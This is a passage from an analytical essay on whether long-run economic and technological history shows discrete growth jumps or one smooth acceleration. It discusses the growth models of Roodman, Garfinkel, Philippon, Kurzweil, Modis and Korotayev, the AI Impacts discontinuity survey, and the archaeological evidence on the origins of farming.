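Roodman saw a remaining flaw in Kremer's statistics. A lucky decade leaves more people and more output, and under the theory this speeds up growth in every later decade. Random events therefore build on each other, and Kremer's method did not allow for that. Roodman's model adds random shocks to the growth process at every moment. Without the shocks, it reduces to one equation:

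growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is population or world product, and s and B are constants. B equals φ − 1, where φ is the exponent from the first section, so y grows exponentially if B is 0 and reaches infinity at a finite date if B is above 0. In Kremer's theory, B is 1.

The time to infinity follows in a few steps. The yearly increase in y is s × y^(1+B). Now consider the quantity u = 1/y^B, which falls to zero as y goes to infinity. By the chain rule, u changes at a rate of −B/y^(B+1) times the yearly increase in y, which comes to −B × s. So u falls at a constant rate and reaches zero after u/(B × s) years. Replacing u with 1/y^B gives 1/(B × s × y^B), and s × y^B is simply the present growth rate. Therefore

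time to infinity = 1 / (B × present growth rate)

Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent. Starting from the 2000 to 2019 growth rate of about 3.65 percent a year, output would become infinite in 1/(0.55 × 0.0365), or about 50 years, near 2069.

With random shocks included, the model gives a range of dates. Its average for future output is infinite because some possible paths explode. Roodman points out that the average stays infinite even for someone who mostly expects stagnation and gives the model only a little weight. This is a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but it doesn't make them likely. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite prize also has an infinite average payout.

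Roodman's model also offers a way to test whether growth was one long acceleration. If growth is a smooth process with random shocks, the Industrial Revolution should look like ordinary good luck. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and compared its forecast with output in 1820. Actual output was higher than forecast, and under the model a result that far off had only about a one-in-ten chance (a p-value of about 0.1). This is weak evidence against a single smooth process, since statisticians usually ask for one in twenty. Even so, Roodman conceded that accelerations may be "best seen as episodic".

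### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a detailed critique of the smooth reading, and Roodman and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied. Garfinkel set out to test the claim that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy, or, in Roodman's terms, that B equals 1.

Garfinkel rejected it. Using population figures up to 1700, he estimated that B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes 1 and includes 0, so on these figures growth before industry might not have accelerated at all. He added that the figures were too poor for the result to be strong evidence. He also thought Kremer's regressions showed only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which was already known. A history with two sudden jumps would produce the same correlation, because the population was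 both larger and growing faster after each jump.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value, and that the important question is whether B is above 0, because the formula reaches infinity only if it is. He is right, though at today's growth rate a B of 0.1 would put that point 274 years away. A positive B is evidence that growth has sped up over the long run, but it leaves open whether the speedup was gradual, because fitting a single curve to a series of sudden jumps would also give a B above 0.

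Christiano argued mainly from simplicity. Without its random shocks, Roodman's equation has two constants besides the starting level, while Hanson's sum of four exponentials has eight numbers, a starting level and a doubling time for each curve. A more flexible theory divides its probability among many possible histories, so any one version of it starts with a lower probability and has to fit the data much better than the simple theory to be preferred. Hanson's curves fit better than a hyperbola, but eight adjustable numbers would help almost any theory fit 54 data points.

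Garfinkel gave simplicity less weight. He thought foraging, farming and industrial economies were so different that it would be surprising if one equation with fixed constants described them all. Farmers, unlike foragers on the move, could accumulate tools, animals and cleared land. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because they would all have had to change at about the same time. If they changed at different times, the overall effect would be gradual. Garfinkel thought they had all changed within a few centuries, and that one could know this without being able to explain it.

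The data cannot settle whether growth came in separate jumps or one long acceleration, as one of Christiano's calculations shows. World output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. Had it grown at the same rate during the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased 13,000-fold. Kremer's population figures rise only 42-fold over that earlier period, so growth must have sped up well before industry. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is much closer to the estimates. Much of the case for acceleration during the farming era therefore depends on a guess about the world's population in the year 1.

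Better data from after 1500 do not help much either. Growth rose over three centuries, as it would on a smooth curve, but a switch between two growth modes could also take three centuries to spread around the world. Garfinkel noted that part of the rise came from the transfer of potatoes and maize from the Americas to the Old World, which may have been a one-off. The transfer could equally count as a result of better ships, and so as part of the general acceleration. Garfinkel also recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

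Garfinkel and Christiano ended up with similar views. Garfinkel thought the two readings were about equally plausible. Christiano described acceleration as happening at random, on a timescale that shortens as growth gets faster, and asked whether "revolutions" are anything more than names people give to the fast periods. He thought the past supported only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether another acceleration is coming soon, but he considered even that a large change from the usual assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades.

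Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes that steady growth is recent and that growth has sped up enormously before, whether the past consisted of separate modes or one smooth acceleration. Both points weaken the objection that explosive growth would break a long pattern of steady growth. He thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if the past consisted of separate modes, because smooth acceleration is also an example of the feedback between ideas and output on which his forecast depends. But most of the support for that feedback comes from economic theory, which doesn't depend on this example. He also suggests that perfect data might show a mixture, with smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

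Karnofsky is persuasive about whether another acceleration is possible, but his argument leaves the count of past ones open.

### How a test chooses the number of breaks

Statisticians usually look for jumps in a series by assuming that a simple rule, such as a constant growth rate, holds for a while. They then search for structural breaks, the dates at which the rule's numbers change. It is hard to decide how many breaks to allow, because adding another never worsens the fit and can improve it, so an analysis with too many breaks can end up treating small fluctuations as turning points.

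The usual solution is to charge a penalty for each break. Imagine twelve measurements of a growth rate, in percent:

1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 7, 7

An analyst divides the series into stretches and adds up the squared distances between each measurement and the average of its stretch. With no breaks, this error is 63. The best single break, between the 3s and the 6s, cuts the error to 9. A second break, between the 1s and the 3s, cuts it to 1, and a third, between the 6s and the 7s, cuts it to 0. The analyst then adds the penalty for each break and picks the number of breaks with the lowest total.

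| Breaks | Error | Total, penalty 60 | Total, penalty 20 | Total, penalty 5 | Total, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 1 | 9 | 69 | 29 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 121 | 41 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 180 | 60 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Number chosen | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The same twelve numbers contain anywhere from zero to three breaks, depending on the penalty. Analysts often set the penalty with a formula based on the amount of noise and the number of measurements, but there are several respectable formulas, and some are stricter than others. Other procedures add a break only when chance alone would rarely produce such an improvement, and the definition of "rarely" then acts as the penalty.

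A penalty resembles the threshold from the first section, since a lower one gives a higher count. But whether a change passes the threshold depends only on its size, while whether it passes the penalty test also depends on how well people recorded it. Suppose that half the measurements above are missing, leaving 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 7. The growth rates change exactly as before, but every error is half as large, so at a penalty of 5 the test finds one break instead of two. Thin records therefore hide breaks, which is a serious problem for prehistory. In a very detailed modern record, even small changes can pass the test.

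### Additive growth

A break test also requires an assumption about how growth behaves between breaks, and most economists assume a constant percentage rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) instead proposes that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, rises by a constant amount each year. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. Growth was therefore about 2.5 percent a year at first, but about 1.25 percent once productivity had doubled, forty years later.

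The evidence for this rule is strong where the data are reliable. Philippon compared forecasts from the two models for 23 countries, and over ten years the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's. The exponential model kept predicting that growth would speed up in absolute terms, but it didn't. The well-known slowdown in US productivity growth disappears under the additive rule, because a constant amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

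Over longer periods the additive model needs breaks, and Philippon finds three:

| Period | Yearly rise in productivity (1930 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Before 1650 | about 0 |
| 1650 to 1830 | 0.00105 |
| 1830 to 1930 | 0.0046 |
| After 1930 | 0.0418 |

These dates are not equally secure, because Philippon ran a formal test only for the last one. Using US data from 1890 to 2019, the test found a single break, in 1933, with a negligible probability that it arose by chance. He links the break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, which came decades after their invention.

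Philippon derived the two earlier dates from British income per head, which he converted into a rough measure of productivity using what he calls "heroic assumptions". One is that people worked the same hours throughout. But he cites research suggesting that they did not, because rural cottage industries spread after 1650 and more people took paid work. So the break in 1650, a century before the usual date for the Industrial Revolution, may partly reflect longer hours.

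The size of the last step is also doubtful. Philippon's long series switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, the date of its largest break, when the yearly rise in productivity increases ninefold. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses only US data and finds an increase of three and a half times, from about 0.02 a year in the early twentieth century to about 0.07 by 1950 (with productivity in 1890 as 1). The break is real in both series, but a fivefold threshold would count it only in the first.

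Jones and his co-authors started with a 90 percent probability on the exponential model and updated it as each forecast could be checked. By the end of the data in 2022, nearly all the probability had moved to the additive model. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, because the jump in the 1930s had made the record curve upward, much as exponential growth would. China's productivity is ambiguous for the same reason, since it went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980. A single jump can look like a smooth acceleration until a long stretch of later data has accumulated, and Garfinkel and Roodman faced this difficulty on a much larger scale.

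### How the baseline changes the count

Jones and colleagues also fitted both models to the same US data with the number of breaks fixed in advance at two, so no penalty was involved. Under the exponential model, growth steps up around the 1940s and down around the 1960s. Under the additive model, there is one clear step up, in the 1930s, and the second break has no definite date because the data barely support it. Only a historian who used the exponential model would have to explain why progress faltered in the 1960s.

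| Rule between breaks | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage | US productivity, 1890–2022 | up around the 1940s, down around the 1960s |
| Constant yearly amount | US productivity, 1890–2022 | up in the 1930s, no clear second break |
| Constant yearly amount | British, then US productivity, 1550–2020 | up in 1650, 1830 and 1930 |
| Growth rate rising with size | world product since 10,000 BC | no breaks in the model, but 1820 is higher than expected |

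Philippon notes that the additive rule needs fewer breaks than the exponential one in modern data. Over longer periods it probably needs more, because a rising straight line reaches zero when extended far enough back, while an exponential curve never does. If US productivity had always risen by 0.025 a year, it would have been zero in 1907. Anyone who assumes additive growth must therefore find upward breaks in a long record, regardless of what actually happened.

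Additive growth also gives a different forecast. It corresponds to a B of −1 in Roodman's equation, so productivity never becomes infinite and its percentage growth falls toward zero. That forecast holds only until the next break, which the model cannot predict. Jones and his co-authors acknowledge that neither of their models could have predicted the change in the 1930s.

Assuming exponential growth can make a smooth curve appear to have breaks. The hyperbolic example from the first section followed one equation throughout, but someone who assumed constant growth rates and used a low penalty for adding breaks could report three in its first 75 years, with the growth rate doubling at each. With a higher penalty, they might report one or two, at different dates. Hanson's growth modes could likewise be pieces of one smooth curve. But the jumps could also have been real, with Roodman's curve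 smoothing over them.

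## Counting from lists of milestones and inventions

Growth records have not settled whether history had separate jumps, so some writers count events instead. They list the great turning points, from the origin of life to the Internet, and look at how the dates are spaced. This avoids guesses about ancient population and income but requires judging which events were important enough to include.

### Kurzweil's countdown

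The best-known example is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Kurzweil used it to argue that evolution and technology have been speeding up together for billions of years. The chart plots more than twenty events. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. For example, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

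Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, because the more recent an event is, the sooner the next one followed.

Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to fit the line, so he made a second chart from fifteen lists by other people and institutions. These included Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer. The points on the second chart scatter more than those on the first but follow the same line.

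The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected most of the fifteen lists for his own research, counted only twelve of them as independent in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He had supplied the dates for Boyer's list, and another list consisted of his own guesses. One list came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list came with dates and covered the whole period from the big bang to the twentieth century.

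Kurzweil's book also divides the history of the universe into six epochs, four of which have begun: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. That makes three past transitions instead of more than twenty, and farming, printing and industry all fall within the fourth.

### Merging 302 events into 28

Modis's lists contained 302 events in all, many of them duplicates or near neighbours. He sorted them into time periods that are longer the further back they go, looked for clusters, and treated each cluster as one "canonical milestone". Kurzweil used the resulting 28 milestones for a third chart.

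The count depends largely on how events are merged into milestones. Modis has a single milestone, dated to about 1950, for the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. A historian who counted these separately would find six turning points instead of one.

The procedure also affects the spacing of the milestones. Suppose the periods run from 10 to 20 years ago, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on, and each yields one milestone. The milestones will then be about twice as far apart with every step back, however the original events were spaced. Modis let the clusters guide his choice of periods, so his procedure was less mechanical than this, but it pushes the spacing in the same direction.

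Modis wanted to measure how much each milestone changed the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

change introduced = constant / years until the next milestone

In his list, 8,200 years pass between the invention of agriculture and the next milestone, but only 45 between the 1950 milestone and the Internet. The formula therefore assigns about 180 times as much change to the 1950 milestone as to agriculture. This figure depends only on the spacing of the dates, not on what farming or the transistor did.

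Some of the dates have since changed a lot. In the 2012 list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people tame fire 325,000 years ago. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the taming of fire first, 700,000 years ago, and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* about 270,000 years ago.

### Korotayev's formula

Kurzweil described the acceleration in his charts as exponential, and wrote that the rate of major shifts now doubles every decade. The rate cannot have doubled that fast for long. If it was one shift per decade in 2000 and had always doubled every ten years, all of earlier history would have contained only one or two shifts.

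The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits far better. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's milestones from the origin of the Milky Way onward and turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones per year. The best-fitting curve was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This formula gives a rate of one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, one per century in 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect.

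Korotayev then did the same with a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked in Moscow without knowing of Modis's project. Modis and Panov had no source in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Panov's list has 20 entries and Modis's has 27, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Panov later added the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which Modis leaves out. Yet the formula for Panov's list is nearly identical to the one for Modis's, with a constant of 1.886, a date of 2027 and an R² of 0.999.

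Korotayev had doubted both lists and still disagreed with many of their entries and dates, but the match persuaded him that the lists reflect a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on Earth.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears. The rates in Modis's list differ by a factor of more than 100 million, so even large errors barely lower the R². For instance, the formula gives about 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while the list gives 1.65 million. The dates of 2027 and 2029 are close, but Panov had used a different method on his own list and got 2004.

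Other lists give dates still further apart. Korotayev also cites Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 calculated a singularity date of 1981. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, fitted the same kind of hyperbola to the stages of technology over the past 40,000 years. The R² was again very high, at 0.99, but the resulting date was in the early twenty-second century.

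| List | Who fitted the curve | Date at which it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko's | Grinchenko | 1981 |
| Panov's | Panov | 2004 |
| Modis's | Modis (exponential version) | about 2022 |
| Panov's | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Stages of technology | Grinin and colleagues | early 22nd century |

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that the long acceleration is ending. He does not expect progress to become infinite then, or even to speed up sharply. He compares his formula with von Foerster's for world population, which has the same shape and gives nearly the same date, and he thinks the pace of milestones has begun to slow, as population growth did.

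If he is right, the milestone lists contain dozens of turning points but hardly any singularities, because a milestone that arrives when the formula predicts continues the trend. Someone in the year 1000 who knew the formula would have expected another great change within about 500 years, and would have been right, since the printing press arrived in that time. The only break with the earlier trend would be the slowdown.

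The formula can also be checked against recent years. After the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, it predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. Modis has recognised only one since 1995, artificial intelligence in 2023. However, someone could fill the other places with smartphones or the pandemic, because the method has no rule for excluding them.

### Modis's S-curve

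Modis used the same 28 milestones as Kurzweil but drew the opposite conclusion. He argues that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. Early on, it looks exponential. The two curves differ by less than 15 percent until the S-curve reaches about 13 percent of its final height.

Modis applied this idea to the total change in the world, using each milestone's number in the list instead of its date. On an S-curve, the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls, so milestones crowd together and later spread out again. If the change per milestone keeps growing exponentially, each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before. Even infinitely many such gaps add up to a finite time, so growth that is exponential by milestone number is hyperbolic by calendar date. Modis could therefore call the pattern exponential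 while Korotayev called it hyperbolic.

Modis's two curves fit the past about equally well, except at the most recent data point. The gap from 1900 to 1950 is 50 years and the gap from 1950 to 1995 is 45, but on the exponential curve the second gap should be about half the first. He therefore preferred the S-curve partly because of the 45-year gap and partly because of what each curve predicted next.

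| Next milestones after 1995 | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In 2012 Modis wrote that, if the exponential pattern held, 2025 alone would have more milestones than the whole twentieth century, which has three in his list. His fitted exponential reaches infinity within a year of 2022. Neither happened. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024), which first appeared in 2022, reported that all five of the milestones the exponential predicted were due and none had occurred.

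The S-curve's forecast was better but also wrong. It put the next milestone in 2033, which Modis had suggested might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. In 2025 he decided that AI had already become a milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than forecast. He now expects the next one in about 2050 to 2052.

This is a fairly loose test, because Modis both makes the forecasts and decides what counts as a milestone. In 2012 he used Facebook as an example of a recent event that people overrate, but the 2025 list includes social media in the same milestone as AI.

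The peak of his curve has also moved. In the earlier fit, it was in the 1990s, at the last milestone on the list. In the 2025 fit, which uses a new list of 14 milestones since the taming of fire, it is just before AI, which is again the last milestone. Both times, Modis concluded that change was at its maximum in his own day.

Modis supports the S-curve with an analogy from physics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the swirls are most complex halfway through, and the mixture is simple to describe at the start and the end. But the cup is a closed system, and Modis acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open one. He also cites a 2011 article in which Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas asked how many singularities are near. They looked at profound social changes over shorter periods than he did, and Modis says their work supports his view that complexity will decline.

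### Why the line points to the present

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a more basic objection to Kurzweil's chart. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* describes how the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line, which had stopped about thirty years before the present. With the line extended, the singularity appeared to be happening right then. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin in 1800, or anyone else at almost any point in history, would have got the same result.

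The reason is that Kurzweil measured time backwards from the present on a logarithmic axis. Such an axis has no zero, so the line can get ever closer to the present without reaching it. Suppose each event comes halfway between the previous event and the present. An event ten years ago would then be followed by another after five years, an event one year ago by another after six months, and an event one day ago by another after twelve hours.

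Choosing a different present hardly changes the chart. If Franklin had measured from 1800, an event we date to two million years ago would have moved by only one part in ten thousand. Nearly all the points would have stayed where they were, and the line would have run down to 1800. The straightness of the line is therefore very weak evidence for the date of a singularity. Only the last few gaps help to date it, and those gaps depend most on what people happen to remember.

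Uneven memory of the past can make steady change look as if it is speeding up. In a hypothetical world where equally important events happen once every ten years, change never speeds up. Two chroniclers in that world, one writing in the year 1000 and the other in 2000, both remember the recent past well and the distant past poorly.

| Years before the chronicler writes | List written in 1000 | List written in 2000 | Years to the next event on the list |
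|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 360 | 1360 | 320 |
| 320 | 680 | 1680 | 160 |
| 160 | 840 | 1840 | 80 |
| 80 | 920 | 1920 | 40 |
| 40 | 960 | 1960 | 20 |
| 20 | 980 | 1980 | 10 |
| 10 | 990 | 1990 | |

Both lists give a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Korotayev's method would give the second list a formula of 2 / (2000 − year), with an R² of exactly 1. That is almost the formula he found for the real lists, even though nothing has accelerated in this hypothetical world. The first list gives the same formula with 1000 in place of 2000.

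The example also weakens the argument from independent lists. Modis and Panov read different books, but the writers all lived in recent times and knew more about recent events. Two lists with this bias would fit the same formula even if they had no events in common.

Now suppose that the list written in 2000 includes every important event, so the acceleration is real. A chronicler in 1850 would know of events in 1360, 1680 and 1840, with gaps of 320 and 160 years. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones are 80, 40, 20 and so on, which add up to 160 years after 1840, so the chronicler would predict the year 2000. Everyone with a good record of a true hyperbola would predict the same date, whereas observers with a biased memory would each predict a date close to their own time.

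Kelly treated Kurzweil's line as exponential growth, and he is right that an exponential curve seems to shoot up wherever the chart ends. But a line that is straight on two logarithmic axes, like Kurzweil's, can be a hyperbola, which shoots up at a fixed date regardless of where the chart ends.

One could distinguish real acceleration from biased memory by comparing lists written centuries apart and checking whether the date they imply stays the same. Modis's and Panov's lists both end close to 2000, so they cannot be used for that test. Growth in world output has certainly sped up since 1700, so biased memory probably does not explain all of the crowding of recent milestones, but the lists cannot be used to determine how much it does explain.

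Modis raised the same doubt himself. He wondered whether people in a thousand years will know what the Internet was, and whether the crowding of milestones "is simply a matter of perception". In 2025 he replied that a handful of supremely important events should survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. Both replies concern old events that are missing from the list, not recent events that may not belong on it.

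Kurzweil (2006) answered Kelly within months in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can't be validly extended along a logarithmic time axis. He wrote that the milestone charts show only that change has accelerated. In his view, a forecast needs a linear time axis, and even then one must check that the technology can keep improving.

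He also denied that the singularity is a point of infinity, and agreed with Kelly that it is not a discrete event. Smooth growth can transform the world once it reaches a certain level. The early Internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in a few years, and only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the effect on society was far greater.

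I think this reply is sound, but if the chart cannot be extended, it cannot count down to anything, despite its title. If a singularity is the stage at which smooth growth begins to transform society, earlier technologies may also have passed through it. Kurzweil does not say how large the transformation must be, so his reply gives no way to count such singularities.

### Surveys with a stated threshold

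The research group AI Impacts instead fixed its threshold in advance. It wanted to know how often technology makes sudden leaps, to help judge whether AI might. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later a new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the leap counts as 95 years.

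The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, ships and chess programs. They counted leaps of at least 10 years and of at least 100 years. They also judged whether each leap was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

| Minimum size | All leaps | Robust leaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years | 39 | 14 |

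The 14 robust leaps of at least a century came from only ten events, because one invention can raise several measures at once. The same data therefore support a count of 88 or 10. The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Early in the project, when the group was offering rewards of $50 to $500 for good examples, Discover reported that the group had listed only two leaps of more than a century, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

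AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain such leaps, so these numbers do not show how common the leaps are. About a third of the trends had a large robust leap, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit for technology in general. A comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, explains that the candidates had already passed two rounds of selection before anyone measured them. AI Impacts' 2020 summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable but the broad outlines as probably correct.

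The choice of baseline matters here as much as it did for economic growth. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had risen slowly since the pyramids. Compared with the tallest structures still standing at the time, it was 54 years ahead.

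Neither of these leaps was a turning point in history, and most of the others weren't either. AI Impacts classified its trends by how closely each one reflects what people want from a technology. Of the 88 leaps, 73 were in single features of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product does its job had only two leaps in total, and neither amounted to a century of progress.

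Even a huge improvement in one feature may bring little overall gain. In energy released per unit of weight, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend for earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy they delivered for their cost. Their effect on war and diplomacy was enormous, but a survey of technical performance does not measure that. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed. It let merchants get prices from across the ocean far sooner, but their goods still travelled by ship.

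Some important advances produced no leap. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, the 2012 program that drew wide attention to neural networks, was not ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar set a threshold for breadth instead of speed. They count general-purpose technologies, which spread through much of the economy, have many uses and make other inventions possible. Their 2005 list has 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. It includes electricity, which took decades to spread, but not the Eiffel Tower. About a third of the entries date from after 1900, so this list too may favour recent events.

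Broad use still does not guarantee a break in the growth of the whole economy. Printing is on the economists' list, and it is one of the few cases in which AI Impacts found a leap across an entire industry. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, a 2.4-fold increase in that industry's growth rate. Even if the whole world economy had sped up by that much, the change would have fallen short of the threefold threshold, the lowest applied earlier to Hanson's growth modes.

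## Were farming and industry single events? The historians' evidence

Farming and industry are on almost every list of turning points, and Hanson would have few left to count without them. Archaeologists and economic historians, who study both in much more detail, disagree about when each began and how long it took. Some doubt that either was a single event.

### The many beginnings of farming

People began to domesticate plants and animals for food about 12,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, identify at least 11 regions where farming began independently. These beginnings cluster in two periods, one from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and the other from about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago, ending after the pyramids at Giza were built.

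Other writers count differently. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed three centres of crop origin in 1924 and later as many as eight, according to *Toward Unifying Global Hotspots of Wild and Domesticated Biodiversity*. The more recent *Spread of the cycles* gives at least six to ten origins of agriculture. Better evidence explains some of the differences, but the count also depends on whether researchers treat people who got the idea of farming from their neighbours as having started independently. Even a single centre can be divided further, because a crop may have no single birthplace. Barley, for example, descends from wild populations spread across the Levant and beyond, as Allaby (2015) explains in *Barley domestication*.

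Farming was also slow to develop in each place. Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen, while domesticated wheat holds them until harvest. Larson and colleagues report archaeological evidence that changes like this took 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice, though some researchers had estimated that early farmers could bring them about in 100 to 200 years. People had often been growing the wild forms for centuries before any change appeared. Some other crops changed faster, including an American squash that lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first evidence of its domestication.

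Many societies took thousands of years to go from their first domesticated crop to being fully agricultural, and some never did. Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues (2021), in *Let's go fishing*, describe a threshold proposed by the archaeologist Bruce Smith, under which a society is fully agricultural once domesticated species supply more than 30 to 50 percent of its yearly calories. Of the 1,290 societies in the ethnographic records that Ahedo and colleagues analysed, a quarter had mixed economies, and all of these included fishing.

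Historians could disagree by millennia about when farming began in the same place, depending on whether they date it by the first domesticated plant or by diet. Domestication of maize began in Mexico about 9,000 years ago, and the crop reached the north coast of Peru by 4800 to 4500 BC. But people there may have eaten it only at ceremonies or in certain seasons until much later, according to *The role of farming and fishing in the rise of social complexity*. *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship* reports that diets in the high Andes stayed much the same for about four thousand years, during which foragers became farmers.

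### The case against an agricultural revolution

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the best-known case against a single agricultural revolution in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that the slow pace of domestication was partly a choice. People in the Middle East grew cereals for some 3,000 years before the plants were fully domesticated. They often planted on river mud that needed little work, and they kept hunting and gathering. Graeber and Wengrow also denied that farming led automatically to private property and kings.

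Other research supports much of this. According to Ahedo and colleagues, one of the few points their field agrees on is that farming was "a drawn-out process rather than a revolution". *Spread of the cycles* adds that people might have hesitated because early farming often yielded fewer calories for the effort than foraging did. Farming made sense only where people had become numerous enough to deplete the wild food. If their numbers fell, they could go back to foraging, and some societies did.

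One reply is that slowness depends on the timescale. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, a review of human evolution, calls domestication "exceptionally fast" from an evolutionary perspective. Four thousand years is 2 percent of the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed, and people lived by foraging for more than 95 percent of that time. Another reply is that farming eventually fed most of the world, however hesitantly it started. Graeber and Wengrow have a strong case against the view that farming swept through each region within a few generations or brought kings with it, but a much weaker one against counting farming as a turning point for its eventual reach, since it didn't have to be quick or deliberate to spread that far.

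### What radiocarbon dates show about growth

If farming started a faster growth mode, populations should have grown faster once people farmed. Kremer's population figures are a poor test of this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the 2020 critique discussed earlier, Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He therefore also looked at archaeological datasets, including radiocarbon studies of particular regions.

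These studies assume that more people leave more charcoal, bone and other material that archaeologists can date. Researchers add up the radiocarbon dates from a region and treat the total for each period as a rough measure of its population. They have to allow for the decay of older material, and for irregularities in the dating method that can create false peaks.

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used 7,900 radiocarbon dates to estimate population growth in Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by about 0.04 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at the same rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not caused a lasting acceleration in population growth.

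Skeletons from early farming cemeteries suggest that women had about two more children each, which seems hard to reconcile with this result. But small changes in births or deaths had a large effect on prehistoric population growth. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman give growth of 0.04 percent a year, and that 4.15 births would double that rate. If farming did add two births per woman, deaths must soon have risen by almost as much.

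The foragers are also a problem for Hanson's interpretation, because their population doubled more than a hundred times faster than in his hunting mode. They cannot have kept up that pace for long. If the world's population had always grown at 0.04 percent a year, reaching a billion in 1800, it would have been only a few people 50,000 years ago. So growth did speed up at some point, but if it sped up among foragers too, the warmer and steadier climate after the ice age may explain it better than farming does.

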